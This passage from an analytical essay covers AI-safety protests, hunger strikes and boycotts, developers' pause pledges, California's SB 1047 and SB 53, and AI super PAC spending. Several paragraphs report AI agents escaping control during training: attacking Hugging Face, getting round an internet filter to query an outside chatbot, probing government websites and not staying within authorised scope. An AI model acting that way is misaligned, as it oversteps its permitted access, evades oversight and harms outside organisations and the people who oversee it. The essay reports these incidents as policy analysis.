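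| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Ban on AI that improves itself | More than 100 |
| Late November 2026 onwards | Hunger strike at Anthropic | Any one of eight conditions | One striker, with a second for a planned four days |

The condition is the most important part of Stop the AI Race's demand, but it is easily left out. Futurism described the March protesters as calling for a complete stop to AI development. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covered the July march in photographs. Some signs there simply read "Pause AI". Other marchers complained about rents, job losses and the environment, and Trazzi led chants cursing Altman and Amodei. Financial Express reported that the companies had not directly answered the group.

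By September the organisers were asking for more. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* describes a march that ended at City Hall, where protesters urged the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI. They also called for a global treaty and asked the developers' employees to quit. The march drew far fewer people than July's, perhaps partly because it fell on a Thursday.

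### Calls to stop outright

Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI and the third of the September 2025 hunger strikers, attached no condition to his demand. For 30 days outside Anthropic he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, and he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately. To comply, Anthropic would have had to give up its main business while its rivals carried on. Outsiders would notice if it stopped releasing models, but they might not know whether it was still training them, because training needs only a data centre with the right chips.

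Other protesters want to stop one kind of work, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train their own successors. This was a main demand on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest stock-market debut on record. StopAI had sung outside the company's headquarters two days earlier, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to KALW's request for comment for *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On 19 November, police arrested four people for blocking the front doors. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, names Reichstadter as one of them and says police planned to release each with a ticket and a court date. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) adds that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned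 from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

A few days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike there. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could both halt its AI research, development and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The strike would also end if a treaty were ratified, or if California or Washington ordered a halt to recursive self-improvement. The other four conditions don't involve concessions, and include a collapse of civil infrastructure and a decline in his health.

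Callender has thought about bargaining more than most. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more. The product warning is easy to check and reveals little new, since Anthropic had already warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. But showing it to customers could reduce sales, and Anthropic can expect his strike to end even if it concedes nothing.

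### What the developers did

While these protests were going on, the developers changed their positions several times, and not always in the direction the protesters wanted.

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, took effect on 24 February 2026, four days before the London march. In the old version, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

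Anthropic later moved towards a conditional promise. Sloan quotes a post by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, about systems that would let developers verify that others had slowed down or stopped. If such systems existed, the institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan sees the spirit of Stop the AI Race's demand in this statement. The logic is very close, but Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a commitment, and it depends on systems that nobody has built.

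In July, Hassabis went further and proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before their launch. If the body found major risks, the developers could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor.

At the end of the month, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to Washington. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the letter but points out that the employees are asking the government to help prepare the tools for a slowdown, not to begin one.

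In August OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models, with limited exceptions. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

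Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, but Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

None of this is the pledge that Stop the AI Race wants. OpenAI's pauses went further than the group asked in one way, because OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI chose the scope itself and restarted the August run within weeks.

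### Protest and the rival explanations

If protesters had caused these changes, the changes should have come soon after protests and resembled what the protesters wanted. Anthropic's February decision came five months after Reichstadter's strike and weakened the company's promise to pause, so it met neither condition. Competition explains the decision much better, since the new policy makes a pause depend on how far ahead Anthropic is.

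OpenAI's own security failures were a clear cause of its pauses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face prompted the first pause. News agencies differ over what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that had got round an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. It might also have feared the public's reaction, but it had an urgent reason to act even if nobody had protested at its office.

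Cause and effect are harder to establish for July 2026 because three events fell within a week. The march was on the 11th, Hassabis proposed a new standards body on the 14th, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th. News of the attack therefore can't have prompted his proposal, and the march, only three days earlier, is unlikely to have done so. Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a collective pause. Amodei had already called for an agency with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Some executives were moving towards a coordinated slowdown before the attack became public.

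The employees' letter came after both the march and the disclosure. Fortune (2026) connects it to widespread alarm inside and outside the companies over the attack. Altman said of the letter's wording, "We helped participate in the language on that," according to SmarterX, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the signatories included chief executives. The letter is therefore poor evidence that employees forced their employers to do anything, but it may show that managers and staff wanted the same thing from the government.

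Critics saw commercial motives in it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories "could just stop", and others thought that large developers were seeking rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Commercial interest could explain why executives prefer a slowdown that binds everyone. It is less able to explain OpenAI pausing alone or shelving a model it had planned to sell, unless the company judged that another accident would cost it more.

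The government won a larger concession from a developer than any of these protests did, and one that a march of 400 people could not have forced. OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

Events also drove the protests. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished press report, says that weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all". If protests and developers' promises both increased in late summer 2026, the same alarming news may have caused both.

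The protests may still have had an indirect effect. Trazzi was asking for a conditional pause outside Google DeepMind four months before a journalist asked Hassabis a very similar question, and the Anthropic Institute's statement resembles a demand that protesters had made outside Anthropic's office. The campaigners may have helped to make the idea familiar, but it is also an obvious idea for anyone who thinks the race is dangerous and doesn't want to lose it. Earlier drafts of the statement, or testimony from its writers, could show whether the protests had any influence. So could a survey asking those who signed the employees' letter what had persuaded them.

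On the present evidence, the protests probably didn't cause any of these decisions. The evidence against their influence is strongest for OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's February change, and weaker for the statements by Hassabis and the Anthropic Institute.

### Nobody to accept the pledge

If Amodei or Altman had made the pledge in order to end the protests, Trazzi could have stopped organising marches against that company, but he had no power over StopAI, PauseAI or Callender. Reichstadter opposes building such systems at all, so a promise to stop when everyone else does would hardly have satisfied him.

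PauseAI praised Hassabis's answer, then marched to Google's offices the same day. In July, Stop the AI Race included Google DeepMind on its march route. Hassabis had not made a formal pledge, so neither group had broken a bargain, but an executive watching from OpenAI would have seen little sign that a partial concession would reduce the protests. Stop the AI Race has also said that marches are "just the start", and its demands had grown by September. In the terms used earlier for what a company will concede to end protests, the threatened harm was modest and conceding would barely have reduced it.

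A chief executive can announce a pledge without anyone having to accept it. But an announcement would leave open which companies count as major, what work has to stop and who decides that the others have stopped. A negotiator would normally settle these questions. An evaluator such as METR might help with the last one, but the marchers have given it no mandate and have not publicly named anyone to speak for them.

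The contacts on record went mostly one way, from protesters to companies, by letter and megaphone, though private talks could have taken place unannounced. Google DeepMind answered PauseAI's letter through a statement to the press. The developers' known bargaining over model releases was with the government. Altman's account suggests that OpenAI also discussed the wording of "Pacing the Frontier" with the people behind it, who therefore had a channel to management that the marchers lacked.

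*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes bypassing the chief executives with a pledge among researchers. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed the same promise. The paper does not specify K or N. A survey would first find out whether any version of the pledge would attract signatures and what was holding people back. The pledge would require much more of researchers than the July letter did, since signing that letter did not commit them to stop work.

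## How frontier AI developers differ from companies in other industries

Competition is the most obvious difference between AI and the egg and timber industries. The timber campaigners could win over Home Depot first and then turn to Lowe's, but Stop the AI Race asks every developer for the same promise at once, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. AI developers also differ from companies in those industries in their customers, staff, stated goals and dealings with governments, and in how easily outsiders can check their promises. Some of these differences help campaigners and negotiators.

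### Rivals

A retailer that changes its wood supplier may pay a little more for wood, but it probably loses few customers to the shop across the road. A developer that stops training more powerful models could fall behind and never catch up. The earlier condition for a concession treated the cost of conceding as a single sum. With the effect of competition separated out, a company concedes when

c + (1 − s)L < (q0 − q1)H,

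where c is the direct cost of the concession, L is the further loss if rivals don't follow, and s is the chance that they do. The right-hand side is still the harm that a company can expect to avoid by conceding. This too is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a campaign would cost a company $1 billion, and conceding would cost $100 million directly but cut the chance of the campaign from 60% to 10%. Conceding would then reduce the expected cost of the campaign by $500 million.

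| Situation | L | s | Expected cost of conceding | Expected harm avoided | Does it concede? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A retailer changes supplier | $100 million | 0.2 | $180 million | $500 million | Yes |
| A developer pauses first | $2 billion | 0.2 | $1.7 billion | $500 million | No |
| The same, but the campaign would do twice the harm | $2 billion | 0.2 | $1.7 billion | $1 billion | No |
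| The same as the second row, but rivals will probably follow | $2 billion | 0.9 | $300 million | $500 million | Yes |
| The developer only pledges to pause if rivals do | $2 billion | 0.2 | $20 million | $100 million | Yes |

The developer in the second row would pause only if it thought its rivals were more than 80% likely to pause too. Doubling the harm lowers that threshold to 55%, which is still a lot to expect of competitors.

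With a conditional pledge, the developer never incurs L, provided it can tell whether its rivals have really stopped. It incurs c only if they do stop, so its expected cost is s × c. Campaigners would presumably reduce their pressure less for a promise than for an actual pause, so in the last row the pledge is assumed to cut the chance of a campaign only from 60% to 50%, which still makes it worth making.

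A developer gives up little by pledging to stop if the others do, mainly because the pledge will probably never take effect. The assumed chance that it does is 20% (s = 0.2). But that chance can rise, since each public pledge gives the other developers more reason to think they would not be stopping alone.

Keeping the pledge costs a developer more when its rivals are more likely to be cheating. If the rivals seem to have stopped, but there is a chance e that one of them is secretly carrying on, pausing costs c + eL, which is $300 million if e is 10% and $700 million if e is 30%. If breaking the pledge would cost the developer an expected $500 million, it pauses in the first case and breaks the pledge in the second. Developers therefore need some way to check on their rivals for the pledge to hold.

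Nobody outside the companies knows how large L is. Users can leave easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which 170 active users of AI chatbots, a fairly tech-savvy group, used nearly three chatbots each on average. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies' safety rules define risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. However, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training in August 2026, so a short pause can't be ruinous.

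Competition makes large demands much harder to win one company at a time. It matters far less for small demands, such as publishing a safety report on time, where L is close to zero and a developer's position is much like a restaurant chain's. Competition also gives campaigners a reason to go to legislators, because a law that binds every developer brings s close to 1 wherever the law applies. Senator Scott Wiener's office described his California bill SB 53 as a way to turn voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field".

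### Customers

A boycott seems unlikely to put much pressure on an AI developer. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so losing a million would hardly affect OpenAI. The QuitGPT campaign is the best test so far of whether such a boycott can work.

Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties launched a campaign in late January 2026 urging users to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The campaign objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political committee supporting President Trump. It also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on ChatGPT. Its grievances did not include the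 risk of losing control of AI.

The campaign's numbers grew fast, partly because it changed what it counted. By 12 February, more than 17,000 people had signed up on its website. The site later claimed 700,000 pledges, which Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* says nobody could independently verify. According to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, the organisers claimed 1.5 million people in early March. They then claimed 2.5 million. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* says the last figure combines people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

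The campaign's growth in early March owed a lot to a decision by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February because it would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at a rate 295% higher than usual, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The article compares this with an "average daily churn" of 9%, which is presumably the normal daily change in uninstalls, since an app that lost 9% of its users every day would soon have few left.

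Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when they passed ChatGPT's for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% that Saturday. OpenAI felt enough pressure to explain that agencies such as the NSA, which gathers electronic intelligence, could not use its services without a change to the contract, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*.

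These figures cover a few days and don't measure how many people cancelled paid subscriptions or decided against buying them. They also don't separate the effect of the boycott from the effect of the news. Claude's downloads were already rising on the Friday, and many people who had never heard of QuitGPT probably switched because they admired Anthropic's refusal. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still going in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public.

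The organised boycott was small beside ChatGPT's user base, but customers switched quickly when the news gave them a reason and a rival had just made the opposite choice. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review that a few cancellations rarely sway a company but that enough of them can put it under pressure. Boycotts are suited to demands that one developer has already met, such as a limit on military use, but are nearly useless for winning a pause. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini has only moved to another company in the race, and a developer that fears losing users to rivals has one more reason not to slow down.

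The same events suggest that customers can reward good conduct. Economists who study these campaigns doubt that an activist group's praise is worth much to a company, but Anthropic gained much goodwill by refusing the Pentagon. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests on this evidence that the company's mission and market may be more compatible than its critics assumed. That may be true of consumers, but the government was threatening to take away business customers at the same time.

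### Staff

AI researchers are scarce, and many of them share the campaigners' fears. An egg producer can usually replace workers who leave, and few of them took the job because they worry about hens. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on earlier work by Haydn Belfield, who attributed the success of activism among AI workers to a coherent culture and to the bargaining power that comes from a shortage of such workers. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company into leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. But Reis also cites evidence that developers have since taken on more military work with less resistance from their staff.

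OpenAI's employees seem to have gotten Brockman to drop a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI regulation, in September 2026. QuitGPT had been demanding this for months. Brockman had already given the network $25 million, and he dropped the second gift after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls massive pushback from the company's employees. The money was his own, so the decision cost OpenAI nothing, and it did not change how the company builds models. The network's growing unpopularity may also have influenced him. Another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, distanced himself from it in mid-October.

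Staff pressure can also work against safety advocates, as it did when OpenAI's employees helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Many employees own shares in their company, so they have a large financial interest in the company's growth despite their fears about AI.

This difference probably helps on balance. Employees can raise a campaigner's concern in meetings that no outsider attends, and the company can't easily ignore people it would struggle to replace. The risk of losing them adds to H in the condition. But the advantage depends on the employees' goodwill. If a protest persuades them, it puts pressure on their managers. A threat against the office makes them side with their managers instead.

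### Developers that say they want the same thing

OpenAI says it exists to benefit humanity, and Anthropic presents itself as a safety company that also sells AI, whereas no chicken company claims that it went into business to protect chickens. Campaigners can quote these aims back at the AI companies, but the aims also make it harder to agree on who the opponent is.

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause on February 24, 2026, and lost the Pentagon contract three days later. The weakened pledge gives campaigners good evidence that Anthropic is just another competitor, while the lost contract gives negotiators good evidence that it will give up business for a principle.

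People can also use a mission as broad as OpenAI's to justify almost anything. ABP Live's *Why Are People Boycotting ChatGPT?* reports that when journalists asked Brockman about his donation to the pro-Trump committee, he connected it to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

Anthropic also does work that moderate advocacy groups do in other industries. It writes to legislators, suggests amendments, endorses bills and pays for election campaigns. KQED reports that Wiener praised it as a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation. A legislator may therefore take Anthropic's approval as a sign that safety advocates are satisfied, although the company would have to obey the law too. Independent groups with personal or financial ties to Anthropic are badly placed to correct that impression.

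The shared aim makes it easier to start talks but harder to tell whether they have achieved anything. A negotiator can deal with this by asking what the developer would have to give up under a proposal, because any promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of a shared aim.

### Checking promises

A frontier AI developer's safety work is harder to check than the number of hens on a farm or the wiring in a garment factory, because the most important part of it happens on the developer's own computers. Many of the developer's promises are also too vague for anybody to check. Two studies from 2025 show that outsiders can learn little from public documents.

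*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company invites outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

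The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study measures what companies disclose, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its models unguarded. Some of the 11 hardly develop models at all, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The researchers blame the design of the agreement, since the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

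Stelling and colleagues studied a different set of documents, the safety frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, but most of the companies could do much better by adopting each other's practices. A company that combined the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%.

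Vague wording explains many of the low marks. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and often don't say who would decide. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or gone back on its word. Like Wang and colleagues, these researchers could judge only documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

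The two studies' scores can't be compared directly because the first measures whether companies have published proof of keeping their promises, while the second measures how much they have promised. A developer could do well on the first by promising very little.

This difference weakens the division of labour. Campaigners who can't see whether a company has complied have no good reason to stop attacking it, so complying brings the company little relief, and q1 in the condition stays high. Negotiators can help by asking for actions that outsiders can see. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done about each part. That would give campaigners something to check, even if the report was disappointing.

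### Governments that need the industry

In most campaigns against companies, the government is either absent or a possible regulator. In AI, it is also a big customer and regards the leading developers as a national asset. Reis argues that states often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them, and that official policy in both the United States and China favours innovation over governance. A government that fears falling behind another government may refuse to slow down alone, just as a developer that fears its rivals may.

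As a customer, the government can punish a developer for being careful. *Pathways to AGI* describes how, in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it gave the military unrestricted access to its models. The label would have ended its federal contracts and stopped companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic, which is a far greater threat than any protest group could make.

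Anthropic refused, and said it would fight any such label in court. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Defense Department then agreed to similar limits in its deal with OpenAI. Anthropic's stand may have made those limits easier for OpenAI to win. Officials may also have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic, which President Trump had just called a "Radical Left AI company".

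Officials can also use this power to promote safety, as when the federal government kept GPT-5.6 from the public until it had tested the model. Government involvement therefore makes the outcome more consequential but doesn't reliably favour either side. Advocates have to persuade the government as well as the developer, and the government may be pressing the developer to drop the safeguards they want.

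### Two bills in California

State legislators have less reason than the Pentagon to want unrestricted access to AI, and those in California have bargained for three years with developers over the details of safety law. Scott Wiener wrote both main bills.

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable if a large AI system killed many people or caused a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. It would also have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance, and let officials act against a developer before any harm had occurred.

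On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused, but not to allow enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener gave Anthropic much of this. The amended bill had no Frontier Model Division and allowed less enforcement before harm, though Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) notes that another state agency could still set binding rules for private auditors. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable". Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024) pointed out that they would give the state less power over AI labs.

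In August Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks, and set out its remaining concerns. Technology companies generally still opposed the bill fiercely, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Wiener had given up real powers for one company's cautious support, and the bill still failed. But the letter made it harder for the rest of the industry to claim that no serious developer could accept such rules.

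Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener followed their report when he wrote SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. The table compares the two bills, taking the dropped provisions from Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the new duties from Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

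| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down fully | No equivalent duty |
| Published information | Not its main purpose | A safety framework, and a report before each new frontier model |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
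| Penalties | Linked to the cost of computing, up to 10% for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |

In July 2025 an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of the bill that required annual audits from 2030, to allow time for a profession of AI auditors to develop. Legislators removed the requirement late in the process. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that exposing a broken promise would now depend almost entirely on somebody inside the company speaking up. Late amendments then narrowed which employees the law protects for doing so, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Each change looks tolerable alone, but together they weakened both ways the state might catch a developer breaking its own rules.

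On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Dario Amodei told KQED that he'd had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 and thought its tests would quickly go out of date. He liked that SB 53 treated small companies differently from large ones, and thought it could go even further. That last remark weakens the case for trading away the audits, because at least one developer might have accepted a stronger bill. But other developers might not have, and the governor had already vetoed one.

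In most industries, companies lobby through a trade association and present a united front. When frontier AI developers disagree about a bill, a negotiator could use one developer's support against the others' objections, but that developer would then get a lot of influence over the text. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's endorsement mattered, since the state Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0.

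### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, and it wanted stronger protection against models that try to get round a developer's own controls. The law's disclosure rules had not covered the attack, according to Politico's reporting in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's wish that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

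Constantin describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once fought. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more cautiously describes a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53. In the letter, OpenAI warned of the costs of differing state rules and asked him to align California's with federal and international ones. The article also points out that SB 53 already required developers to assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

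OpenAI's proposal is narrow and closely fits the company's own accident. But it would restore, in a limited form, the idea that the law should apply before a model's release, which Wiener lost when SB 1047 failed. The accident led to this proposal after protest and patient negotiation had not revived the idea, and by then there was a law to amend.

After the attack, OpenAI had to monitor its own training more closely, whether or not the law required it. This gave it a reason to want its rivals to do the same, as Citigroup had after its settlement. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models, so OpenAI could fairly say that other developers had the same problem. Campaigners can use a request like this without trusting the company's motives, but they should check what it leaves out, since OpenAI did not ask California to restore the audits.

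### Subpoenas to the critics

Besides conceding or refusing, developers can respond to critics with legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, and suspected that he was behind some of its other critics. Its lawyers subpoenaed documents from several nonprofit groups, including Encode and The Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public that October. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home at dinner time, and that it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. Both men saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them,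 and both denied that Musk funded their work.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, so it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it was coordinating with him. Companies do use such demands to learn about the allies of a rival like Musk, but that hardly explains why OpenAI asked for messages with legislators about a state bill, or why it sent demands to The Midas Project, which had not joined the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

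A small group that receives a subpoena loses time and pays legal fees even if it hands over nothing. The subpoena also makes people more careful about what they write to each other. Campaigners and negotiators work best when they share information, as the unions and campaign groups did before the Bangladesh Accord. They will share less if a developer might later read their messages.

### Money in elections

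Political spending is a more direct response to legislators like Wiener. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest in AI, began in August 2025 with money from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It wants a single set of national rules to replace state laws such as SB 53. HR NEWS explains in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's committee, which spent heavily against candidates who favoured regulation and gave money to sympathetic ones in both parties.

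Zac Moffatt, one of the leaders of Leading The Future, told the Daily Caller News Foundation for its article *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the group supports innovation along with "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group aims to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety".

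Its main opponent is Public First, which supports stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. When Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, it said that AI companies had a responsibility to help make the technology serve the public. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since rules it can meet more easily than its rivals would help it compete.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat was a clear warning to any legislator thinking of opposing developers, but it also created problems for the winners. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised AI safety advocates. After the race, OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's next donation.

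By the autumn the networks were much more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties. According to his figures, which HR NEWS relays, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Both networks claimed success in November. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Ten of Public First's 17 won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that $3 million of Public First's money went to a committee supporting Wiener. It also reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the industry's biggest gamble, the Republican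 senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina.

The election results are weaker evidence of a setback for the AI industry than Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, suggested when he called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including several whom Public First had supported (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats did well nearly everywhere (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), so many of these candidates would probably have lost even without the industry's backing.

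Voters' opinions may matter more to legislators than the spending does. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But blocking a law takes less support than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the US Senate, so the industry may need only a moderate number of friendly senators.

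Safety advocates also use threats and rewards in elections. Public First mostly spends money supporting its allies. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, spent more than $1 million campaigning against two candidates, both of whom lost. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules. QuitGPT's organisers now ask candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money, and QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* claims the support of more than 50 organisations.

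A legislator who writes AI law can therefore expect both attack and support, which was not true when Wiener introduced SB 1047. That probably makes it safer to bargain hard with OpenAI, but it could make it more awkward to do so with Anthropic, which has helped fund the campaigns of some of the people who will write the next law.
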